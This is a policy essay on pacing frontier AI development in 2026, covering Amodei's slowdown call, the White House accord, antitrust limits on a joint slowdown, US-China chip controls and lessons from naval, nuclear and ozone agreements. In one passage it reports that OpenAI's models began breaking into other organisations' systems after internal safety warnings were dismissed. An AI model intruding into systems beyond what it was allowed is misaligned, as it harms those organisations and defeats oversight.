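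He also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He wrote that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He thought slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gave researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability and they used that time well.

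According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), his rivals agreed within nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of the three specified a speed or a date.

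Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had come out against a slowdown two days earlier, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control, or "an election-season psyop" (the midterm elections were 51 days away).

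Trump answered the next day that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy and asked why company leaders would want rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Members of Congress were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI, but CBS News described Congress that month as stalling.

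On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". The accord asks companies for four layers of checks, including reviews by outside evaluators and independent board-level supervision, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary, while Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

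The accord adopts Amodei's first step, embedded evaluators, which makes it more useful than its critics might admit. But it sets no pace, and it relies on companies to act on what their own controls find. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings. Months after those warnings, the company's models began to break into other organisations' systems. An outside evaluator could have made the warnings harder to ignore, but only a regulator or a court could have forced the company to act on them.

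### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Price fixing is the usual example, but an agreement to improve products more slowly can also harm customers. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled.

Amodei anticipated the problem and wrote that the government should mediate talks between the companies, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Six days after his essay, on 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to a slowdown, mostly on the day of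 the essay, and that the slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

The plaintiffs would first have to prove an agreement. Under American law, it is not enough that several companies acted alike if each decided for itself. Amodei committed only his own company, and only to the evaluators. He described a joint limit as a future step that would need government support. Musk's three words of praise contain no commitment. But the heads of four competing companies said publicly on the same day that they favoured a slower pace, and an agreement can be illegal without a written contract.

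If a court did find an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete for work on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering, but the Court rejected this defence. Competitors can defend a restraint by showing that it helps competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public.

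Amodei's main argument is close to the one the court refused to hear. He wrote that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom that makes the risks of AI more acute, so in his view competition itself is part of the problem. The companies would do better to argue that customers want safe products and that common standards help them compare products. That argument could justify shared tests, but it would be much harder to use to justify a cap on how fast anyone's models may improve.

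The legal risk therefore depends on what the companies agree to do:

- Warning one another about a newly discovered danger is probably safe, since it leaves each company free to build what it likes.
- Setting common safety standards is riskier, especially if the leading companies write them in a way that smaller competitors cannot meet.
- Agreeing on a maximum rate of progress carries the most risk, because less competition is the purpose of the agreement.

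Pacing depends most on the third kind of agreement, which is a problem for Amodei's plan. Shared warnings and tests can make each AI system safer, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm slows down only if it expects its rival to slow down too, or if the danger is very high.

Antitrust damages for a slowdown agreement may be small relative to the companies' value. Suppose 20 million Americans pay $20 a month for AI services and a slowdown makes the services worth 5 percent less. The loss would be $240 million a year, which antitrust law would triple to $720 million. Any one of the four companies could have to pay all of it, though that is less than 0.05 percent of the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic was aiming for. But business customers could also sue, and a court could order the companies to end their agreement. Such an order could harm the pact more than the damages would, because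 the pact depends on its members believing it will last.

### Exemption, guidance or a law

An exemption would remove this uncertainty. Its supporters can point out that without one, the companies' lawyers will advise them to avoid even useful conversations. They can add that a narrow waiver could cover discussions of safety but not of prices or customers. The waiver could also expire after a year or two, or apply only when a government official is present.

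Officials in the administration and Congress disliked the idea. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce federal antitrust law, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while also lobbying for regulation. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The companies nevertheless took their request to Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had written of a narrow waiver.

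"Moat-digging" means building an advantage that keeps competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request "a ruse". The accusation has some force where compliance is expensive, since Anthropic can afford embedded evaluators more easily than a start-up can. It fits less well with a cap on the most capable models, which would stop the leaders first and let their competitors catch up.

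Amodei's later proposals also look unlike a typical attempt at regulatory capture. In November he outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and rules on the pace of frontier development. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should mostly be free to go further, and that complying with the law should not protect a company that fails to take reasonable care. A company seeking protection would want the law to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits.

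Sincerity does not settle who should decide, though. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that the present race could lead to the worst outcomes, but he objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, similarly said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. He was suing to stop a slowdown by the companies, though he seems to fear their technology as much as Amodei does.

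The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected short answers from antitrust experts with a range of political views. Most opposed an exemption from antitrust law, and the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would be useful. One expert noted a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another feared that technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, and said agencies can easily amend guidance. At least one thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance, to avoid a slippery slope. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave the companies more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

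One such route is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. This would probably be enough for shared tests and incident reports. It would give companies less assurance about a joint speed limit, because private customers could still sue. An American letter or exemption also would not protect the companies from European competition law.

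The government could avoid the dispute by setting the limit itself, because a company that slows down to comply with the law has not made an agreement with its rivals. Companies are free to ask for such a law, which may explain why the plaintiffs say they do not object to lobbying for AI regulation or for an exemption. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation in advance because, in this expert's view, the major developers have already shown that they lack the incentive to keep AI safe.

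In the autumn of 2026, the administration refused both routes to a binding joint limit. Trump rejected regulation, and his officials opposed the exemption that would have let companies agree on a limit without regulation. Each company could still slow down alone, and Sacks treated whether they did so as a fair test of their honesty. But a company could believe everything in Amodei's essay and still decline to slow down alone, since doing so while a rival keeps racing costs it money and may make nobody safer.

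### Chip controls and Beijing's reply

Amodei limited the slowdown he proposed to the size of the American lead. He wrote that if companies in democracies slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects would pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk".

Taken literally, this allows very little pacing. Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months at full speed, and the best Chinese company is three months behind, roughly as Raschka estimated for Moonshot's public models. The Chinese company would get there in 15 months, so the Americans could take only three extra months, while Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. To give them one extra year, the Chinese company would have to spread its 15 months of progress over 24 months, working at 63 percent of its present speed. To give them two, it would have to slow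 to 42 percent.

Only an agreement with Beijing or a shortage of chips could slow a Chinese company that much. Amodei asked for both, writing that global pacing would need China's cooperation. He also wrote that Washington should keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, because a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the world.

Beijing responded mainly to the second request. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told ABC News that it is unclear what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its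 access to computing power.

The chip controls probably enlarged the American win-set and shrank the Chinese one. Senators who fear losing the lead are more likely to accept a slowdown if China cannot use it to catch up. For the same reason, Chinese officials would see accepting a slowdown under chip controls as agreeing to stay behind.

The timing made this worse, because a few days before the essay, the FBI and two other American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models by training on their answers. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry. Anthropic's models were among those the developers were accused of copying, so the company's chief executive would have struggled to sound neutral.

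Still, Beijing had rejected an American executive's terms without rejecting the idea of a limit. Less than two weeks later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up their AI dialogue and incident channel. Amodei kept his chip demands. In his November essay, he called on the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and he backed three bills on the subject.

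A more promising bargain might be for Washington to let Chinese companies rent more computing power in foreign data centres for as long as Beijing kept a verified limit on AI development. Renting would let Washington cut off access if Beijing broke the deal, whereas it could not recover chips it had sold. But Washington would have to trust inspectors to notice a breach in time, and critics in Congress could fairly say that it was helping its main competitor.

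### What the two governments have made companies do

Both governments have power over their AI companies. The clearest American case is the June order on foreign users, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most capable models in the world, for everyone. Washington needed neither a treaty nor a vote in Congress to issue the order. According to Parekh, the models were off the market for twenty days, and the government then restricted OpenAI's models too.

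This is strong evidence that a government can control a release, but weaker evidence that it can control development, because the order did not require Anthropic to stop training anything. The government could also easily see whether the company had obeyed. A training run inside a private data centre is harder to see, and a company could hide one by describing it as routine work on an older model.

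The Pentagon, by contrast, used its power against a firm that wanted limits. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any such restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

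A company thus suffered for trying to limit what its customers could do with AI. Other companies may conclude that restraint is risky when the customer is the state. The case also shows that courts can check the government. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in August a federal court in California found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A president who ordered a company to stop training could expect a similar court challenge.

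On 16 October, China's government proposed export controls on 23 technologies, including some that involve AI models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt. The list is not final, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

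Beijing's draft is more like Washington's June order than a safety limit, because both concern what foreigners can get. China's commerce ministry did list preventing misuse among its aims, and registering models before export could later help to enforce a limit on dangerous ones. For now, though, Moonshot could train the world's most capable model without breaking the export rules, as long as it did not deploy the model abroad.

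### Companies' influence on Washington

Washington accepted evaluators on a voluntary basis and refused the rest of what the four laboratories asked for in September. Washington would probably have accepted more if AI companies controlled American policy. The usual problem in a two-level game is that a government agrees to a limit abroad and then cannot persuade its own firms to accept it. Here, the leading firms said they would accept a limit, but their government did not want one.

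The executives may have been more willing to ask for a limit than to live under it. Asking carried little risk if they expected Trump to refuse. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, since Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to ban the most advanced AI. Anthropic's later decision to delay a training run by six weeks is better evidence of its intentions, because the delay set back its own work.

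Nvidia wants something different from Washington. It sells chips to nearly everyone in the race, so a slowdown could reduce its sales at home, and export controls reduce its sales in China. Amodei's plan includes both a slowdown and export controls. According to Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), Huang and Amodei have been on opposite sides over China and open-source AI all year. In the first week of December, Huang briefed two House committees behind closed doors and was due before the Senate Banking Committee.

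Such access does not always bring success. In November the Commerce Department made it harder for China to get advanced chips, despite Huang's views. Huang and the White House already held the same view of a slowdown, so it is hard to tell whether he persuaded Trump or shared his opinion. The evidence supports only the claim that chipmakers give a president who dislikes limits a respectable ally inside the industry.

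Public offerings could matter more in the long run. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Once ordinary investors and pension funds own such a company, a limit on it would cost voters money. At a $2 trillion valuation, a rule that lowered the company's value by 10 percent would cost shareholders $200 billion, and many of them would complain to a president who already talks about bankruptcy.

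Altman gave this as a reason to delay going public. He said that OpenAI would not do so until it could "make confident safety decisions", and he thought the company could do its safety work better in private. But private investors also want a return, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

### Who would decide in Beijing

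China has had no public episode like the one in September. Berkowitz writes that nobody there was having "the same kind of we'd-better-stop moment". The first twenty signatories listed on the July letter all work for American companies. But after the crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and 2022, silence from Moonshot or DeepSeek is weak evidence of what their researchers believe.

The crackdown suggests that the Communist Party's leaders can discipline any company once they decide to, but it is less clear who would advise them to do so. In September, the foreign ministry talked about global cooperation on AI, and the commerce ministry defended Chinese developers against the charge of copying. The head of the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. These positions are compatible, but each ministry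 would probably write a different limit.

Asia Society found that no Chinese agency has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The people who best understand those models work in companies and universities, while party leaders and ministries have the authority to act on a warning. A similar gap between expertise and authority appeared at the 2024 talks in Geneva, where diplomats led the Chinese delegation. The gap is milder in the United States because scientists can publish open letters, attract press coverage and put public pressure on senators, although none of this has yet produced a law.

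Local governments would complicate enforcement. Chinese cities compete for technology companies with money, land and cheap computing power, and their officials benefit when a local company succeeds, so an inspector sent to Hangzhou to examine DeepSeek might get limited help from the city. Competition among the companies would help enforcement, because a rival that suspected DeepSeek of exceeding a limit would have a strong reason to report it, provided it knew which office to contact.

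Beijing could therefore probably enforce a limit that its top leaders cared about, if they named an agency to run it. Until they do, foreign governments should be careful about treating every Chinese breach as a decision by Xi, because an overambitious mayor could also cause one.

### Power and willingness

The next table separates a state's power to restrain its companies from its willingness to limit how capable their models become.

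| Evidence | Power over companies | Willingness to limit development |
|---|---|---|
| June order on Anthropic's models | High over releases | Little, since it concerned foreign users |
| Pentagon designation | High, but courts disagree | Negative, since the government opposed a company's own limits |
| Refusal of rules and an exemption | High, because companies fear antitrust suits | Very low |
| White House accord | Untested, because it is voluntary | Some interest in safety checks, none in pacing |
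| China's licensing of chatbots | High over public products | Unclear, since it does not cover training |
| China's October draft | Potentially high over exports | Little, though it aims partly to prevent misuse |

Both governments have made companies change what they sell or to whom, so a lack of power over companies is not the main obstacle today. They have used that power mostly to protect secrets or gain an advantage over each other. Neither has tried to limit training, and if one did, companies' resistance might become the main obstacle.

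The US government's willingness to limit its AI firms could change soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and several of their leaders have called for sweeping action on AI. They could pass a version of Amodei's five principles, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. Even then, a law that slowed only American companies could slow them by no more than their lead over China, which is the limit Amodei himself set.

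## Have leading states bound outsiders and their own industries before?

Rival governments have limited their own industries before, and each time they had to deal with countries that stayed outside the agreements. In 1922, five naval powers agreed to stop building battleships, but the limits collapsed after about fifteen years. From 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep nuclear weapons from spreading while companies in several countries competed to sell reactors, and the rules had large gaps for almost two decades. Under a 1987 agreement, governments phased out nearly all of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

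### Warships, 1922–1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning bigger battle fleets amid strikes and recessions. At a conference in Washington, they agreed with France and Italy on fixed ceilings for capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a fleet. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (UK Treaty Series, 1924) allows 525,000 tons each to the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start building a new capital ship for ten years.

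Conditions for the naval treaty were unusually good. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936*, points out that a warship was easy to measure, hard to hide, slow to build and useless for anything but war. All the navies outside the treaty were negligible. The five governments also saved money. A history published by the U.S. Naval Institute describes how finance ministers slashed defence budgets while the navies scrapped ships exactly as the treaty required.

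The treaty constrained outsiders by restricting its members' shipyards. A British yard could not build a foreign customer a larger battleship than the treaty allowed the Royal Navy, and no member could sell or give its warships to another navy. A country outside the treaty that wanted a bigger ship would have had to build it without help from the world's leading yards.

But the treaty capped total tonnage only for capital ships and aircraft carriers. Governments could build as many other warships as they liked, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. Naval architects therefore designed cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, which became known as "Washington" cruisers.

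The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to close this gap. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, most of them small and cheap, to protect the sea routes of its empire. The Americans wanted fewer, more powerful ships and equality with Britain. They read the British proposal as allowing Britain at least 426,000 tons of cruisers, more than it already had. The talks failed. American supporters of a bigger navy then introduced a bill for 71 new ships at $740 million. The House of Representatives cut the bill to 15 cruisers and one aircraft carrier before passing it.

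Shipbuilders stood to gain from this failure because the limits had taken much of their business. In Britain, some yards closed and others turned to merchant ships. American yards suffered less, but three shipbuilding companies hired William Shearer, a publicist who passed for a naval expert, to attend the Geneva conference. Time's *Lobbyist Shearer* reports that he spent six weeks there trying to keep Britain and the United States from agreeing on cruisers. He later circulated the same arguments in Congress to support the cruiser bill.

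The arrangement became widely known in 1929, when Shearer sued the companies for $257,655 in back pay, according to Time's *Arson*. In *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction* (1929), President Hoover accepted that any American could campaign openly for a larger navy, but objected to companies doing so secretly while seeking naval contracts. Bethlehem Steel replied that it had paid a third of a $25,000 fee for an observer, and that the propaganda was Shearer's own idea.

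It is unclear how much Shearer achieved. Time's *Epic Lobby* quotes a New York Times correspondent who thought that if the companies had hired him to help wreck the conference, "he earned his money". The Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist* reports that Shearer first took credit for the conference's failure but later told a Senate committee that he did not claim to have broken it up. Hall considers the effect of the hostile press coverage "impossible to assess" and blames the failure mainly on the gap between what Britain said it needed and the equality that the Americans wanted. By Hall's account, the Senate inquiry helped the next conference by turning American opinion in favour of limits.

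That conference, in London in 1930, set limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy did not accept these limits. Japan was allowed almost 70 percent as much tonnage as the United States in these classes overall, but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers, which its admirals cared about most. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed Emperor Hirohito's help to get the treaty approved. Six weeks later, a gunman shot him, and he eventually died of his wounds. Opponents of the treaty gradually drove its supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

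Japan demanded equal ceilings for the three largest navies, and when Britain and the United States refused, its delegates walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936. Hall calls the original ratio a "disastrous mistake", partly because it isolated the pro-Western Japanese leaders who had accepted it. Japan had already bent the rules by declaring some of its cruisers at 10,000 tons when they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more. Foreign governments could check the number of Japan's ships much more easily than their displacement.

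Other countries' navies had also become harder to ignore. The Soviet navy worried Germany, the German navy worried France, and the French navy worried Britain. Britain tried to get the outsiders to accept limits one at a time, but Germany would do so only if the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet Union wanted bigger guns and more cruisers. Britain conceded most points, and Germany and the Soviet Union both signed in July 1937. Hall concludes that these late agreements did not change what their signatories did. The old system had failed, in Hall's view, because it was "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive", and Britain widened it only by giving up most of its content.

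### Nuclear supply, from 1968

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections, and in return they can get civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly sponsored the treaty during the Cold War. But nuclear material and equipment came from several competing exporters, and one of the most important, France, refused to sign.

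On 18 May 1974, India tested a nuclear device. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced its plutonium, and the United States had provided heavy water. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that Kissinger, then US secretary of state, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy". He chose a small, private meeting of the main suppliers over a large public conference, and approached Moscow and Paris first.

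France mattered because it could undercut other suppliers by selling without inspections. Even before India's test, American officials had warned that suppliers might ignore common rules if they feared this. Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without France. France did not want to look like a member of a "cartel" of nuclear powers, but it had reasons to cooperate. It had invested in uranium enrichment, which produces reactor fuel and can also produce bomb material, and would lose business if many other countries learned to enrich uranium. It also bought highly enriched uranium from the United States. France joined after Kissinger promised that the group would decide everything by consensus.

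Reaching consensus required a weaker agreement. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, describes how the seven founding members quickly agreed on a list of exports that would require inspections. They could not agree on whether a buyer had to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors or only those that used imported items. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted the stricter rule, and France refused. But France did want the rules to be similar enough that no supplier could win customers by asking for fewer guarantees.

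Two existing deals tested the group immediately. West Germany had agreed to sell Brazil reactors and the technology to make nuclear fuel, and France had agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. The members left both deals to private talks between the governments concerned. France tightened the conditions on its sale, then withdrew in 1978 after American pressure. West Germany went ahead with its sale to Brazil.

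Pakistan had another route to a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, the European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home. Pakistan could then buy parts from European firms, and many of these parts were ordinary industrial goods that appeared on no control list. Stewart found that Britain knew about such purchases as early as 1976. However, the suppliers' group stopped meeting in 1978 because it could not settle the dispute over inspections, and governments took several years to arrange even improvised controls.

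Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of middlemen and workshops in several countries. After the network was exposed, Pakistan's government pardoned him and denied having authorized the sales. Other governments could not be sure whether the sales were state policy or private business, and the same uncertainty surrounds involuntary defection.

The suppliers met again in 1991, after inspectors discovered how advanced Iraq's secret nuclear programme was, and then adopted the stricter inspection rule and controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Stewart therefore dates a fully working group only to the 1990s, nearly two decades after India's test. The group now has 48 members, including China, and coordination is still voluntary, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. In 2008,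 the group granted India an exception to its export rules, although India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has since refused to admit India and Pakistan because they remain outside the treaty, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.

Despite these gaps, nuclear weapons spread more slowly than many people had feared. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but half a century later there were nine. The suppliers' group was only partly responsible, since alliances and the cost of a bomb also discouraged many governments. An American official who assessed the group's first guidelines thought they closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own.

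### Ozone, from 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The American company DuPont made 20 to 25 percent of the world's supply, according to Montague's *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*. After scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, DuPont opposed further regulation for about a decade. In a position statement, the company said any damage would be gradual, so there was time to wait for research.

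In 1986, DuPont came out in favour of worldwide limits. Scientists had found a 40 percent drop in ozone over the South Pole each winter, and tighter American rules looked increasingly likely. But DuPont did not want rules for the United States alone. *Du Pont*, a critical history by Greenpeace, quotes the company's 1987 testimony that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Limits on American producers alone would have helped their foreign competitors. Worldwide limits would bind those competitors too and create a market for substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to develop.

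DuPont could also afford to give up CFCs, which brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. Yet Greenpeace writes that the company suspended its research on substitutes after Ronald Reagan became president, because it no longer expected regulation. Falkner (2005) argues that firms' control over new technology gives them influence over what governments can agree to. In DuPont's case, the prospect of regulation also influenced whether the firm worked on new technology.

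Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It first froze CFC production, then required a 20 percent cut in consumption by mid-1994 and another 30 percent by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman still saw no scientific need for dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after an international team reported that ozone had fallen by as much as 3 percent over parts of the United States and Europe, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas then urged all nations to ratify the protocol faster.

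The protocol also made it expensive to stay outside. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and, later, exporting CFCs to them. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. The agreement took effect only once countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so an outsider lost access to most of the market from the beginning.

In the earlier example of ten countries, only three held back, because a fourth would get 1.5 by joining them and 3 by staying out. Now suppose the members impose such a ban by refusing to trade with outsiders, and each lost trading partner lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.4.

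| Countries already holding back | Next country gets by joining | By staying out, without a trade ban | By staying out, with a trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 9 | 5.4 |

With three members, the trade ban alone doesn't bring in the fourth country, which still does better outside by 0.3. The members each gain 1 if it joins, so they can easily pay it slightly more than 0.3. Every remaining country then does better by joining, even without payment, and nobody gains by leaving. The example leaves out the ban's cost to members, which is highest when most countries are still outside.

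Large countries can demand payment for joining even when the trade ban would hurt them. China and India used few CFCs in the 1980s but expected to need many more refrigerators, and they would not join without financial and technical help. In 1990, the members created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They planned to spend $160 million over the first three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. Developing countries also got ten extra years to meet the limits. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every member of the United Nations did. The trade ban and the fund operated at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

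The most serious known breach came after 2010, the deadline by which developing countries, too, had agreed to end CFC production. From about 2013, emissions of CFC-11, a type used in foam, rose when they should have been falling. Scientists reported the increase in 2018, and a year later a team traced much of it to eastern China. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how the team combined measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of how the wind carries pollution.

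CFC-11 emissions from eastern China rose from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to 13,400 in 2014–2017, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The rise accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the estimated global increase. The underlying paper, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, gives the rise as 7,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 3,000, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

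The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* reports that the campaign group had already found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers. Foam samples the group tested from three companies all contained CFC-11, according to Caixin Global's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). Beijing disputed the evidence, but emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019. Beijing had little to gain from illegal foam, so this was probably involuntary defection. Other members could respond by demanding better enforcement, without having to resume making CFCs themselves.

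### How AI compares

| | Warships | Nuclear supply | Ozone | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | Five main navies | Seven suppliers at first, 48 members later | A few large chemical companies led the market | About four companies at or near the frontier, with many behind them |
| Visibility of a breach | Ships easy to count but hard to weigh | Reactors easy to see, small purchases easy to hide | Emissions measurable from abroad, but only after years | Releases easy to see, training and internal use hard to see |
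| Industry's gain from a common rule | Negative for shipbuilders | Protection from undercutting | A market for substitutes | Protection from rivals for AI developers, negative for chipmakers |
| Penalties on outsiders | Members' yards could not build them oversized ships | Refusal of supplies, left to each member | A trade ban | None, because there is no agreement |

The naval treaties failed despite having few members, while the ozone agreement succeeded with many, which is evidence against the view that more players make restraint fail. But a few companies made a large share of the world's CFCs, a concentration similar to that in AI, and the leading producer eventually supported the limits.

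Anthropic and OpenAI resemble DuPont in 1987, since they say they would accept a rule for everyone but fear one that binds only themselves. But DuPont gave up only a small part of its business and could sell its customers something else. Frontier models are the core of the AI companies' business, and nobody has a safe substitute that does the same work. If alignment research produced one, a common safety rule could create a market for it, as the CFC limits did for new refrigerants. Until then, a cap on development would mostly cost the companies revenue.

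Nvidia's position is closer to that of the shipbuilders, because a slowdown would reduce its orders. Jensen Huang has opposed a slowdown openly, though, which Hoover said shipbuilders were entitled to do. Governments also have less to gain financially than they did in 1922. A battleship holiday saved taxpayers money, but private investors pay for most frontier AI. A limit would therefore save the US Treasury little and might reduce its tax revenue.

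AI development is also harder to observe than shipbuilding. A data centre is as visible as a shipyard, but its owner can switch the same chips from serving customers to training a new model without changing anything that a satellite could see. Inspectors would have to look inside. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access that proves one side's compliance can also reveal weaknesses for the other to exploit. Martin and Kelly are more hopeful, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

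Inspections would also have to detect breaches much faster than CFC monitoring did. Scientists took about five years to report the rise in CFC-11, and the ozone agreement survived because the damage built up slowly. Five years is about twenty times Moonshot's present lag behind the public frontier, so a breach that went undetected for that long would probably have already decided the race.

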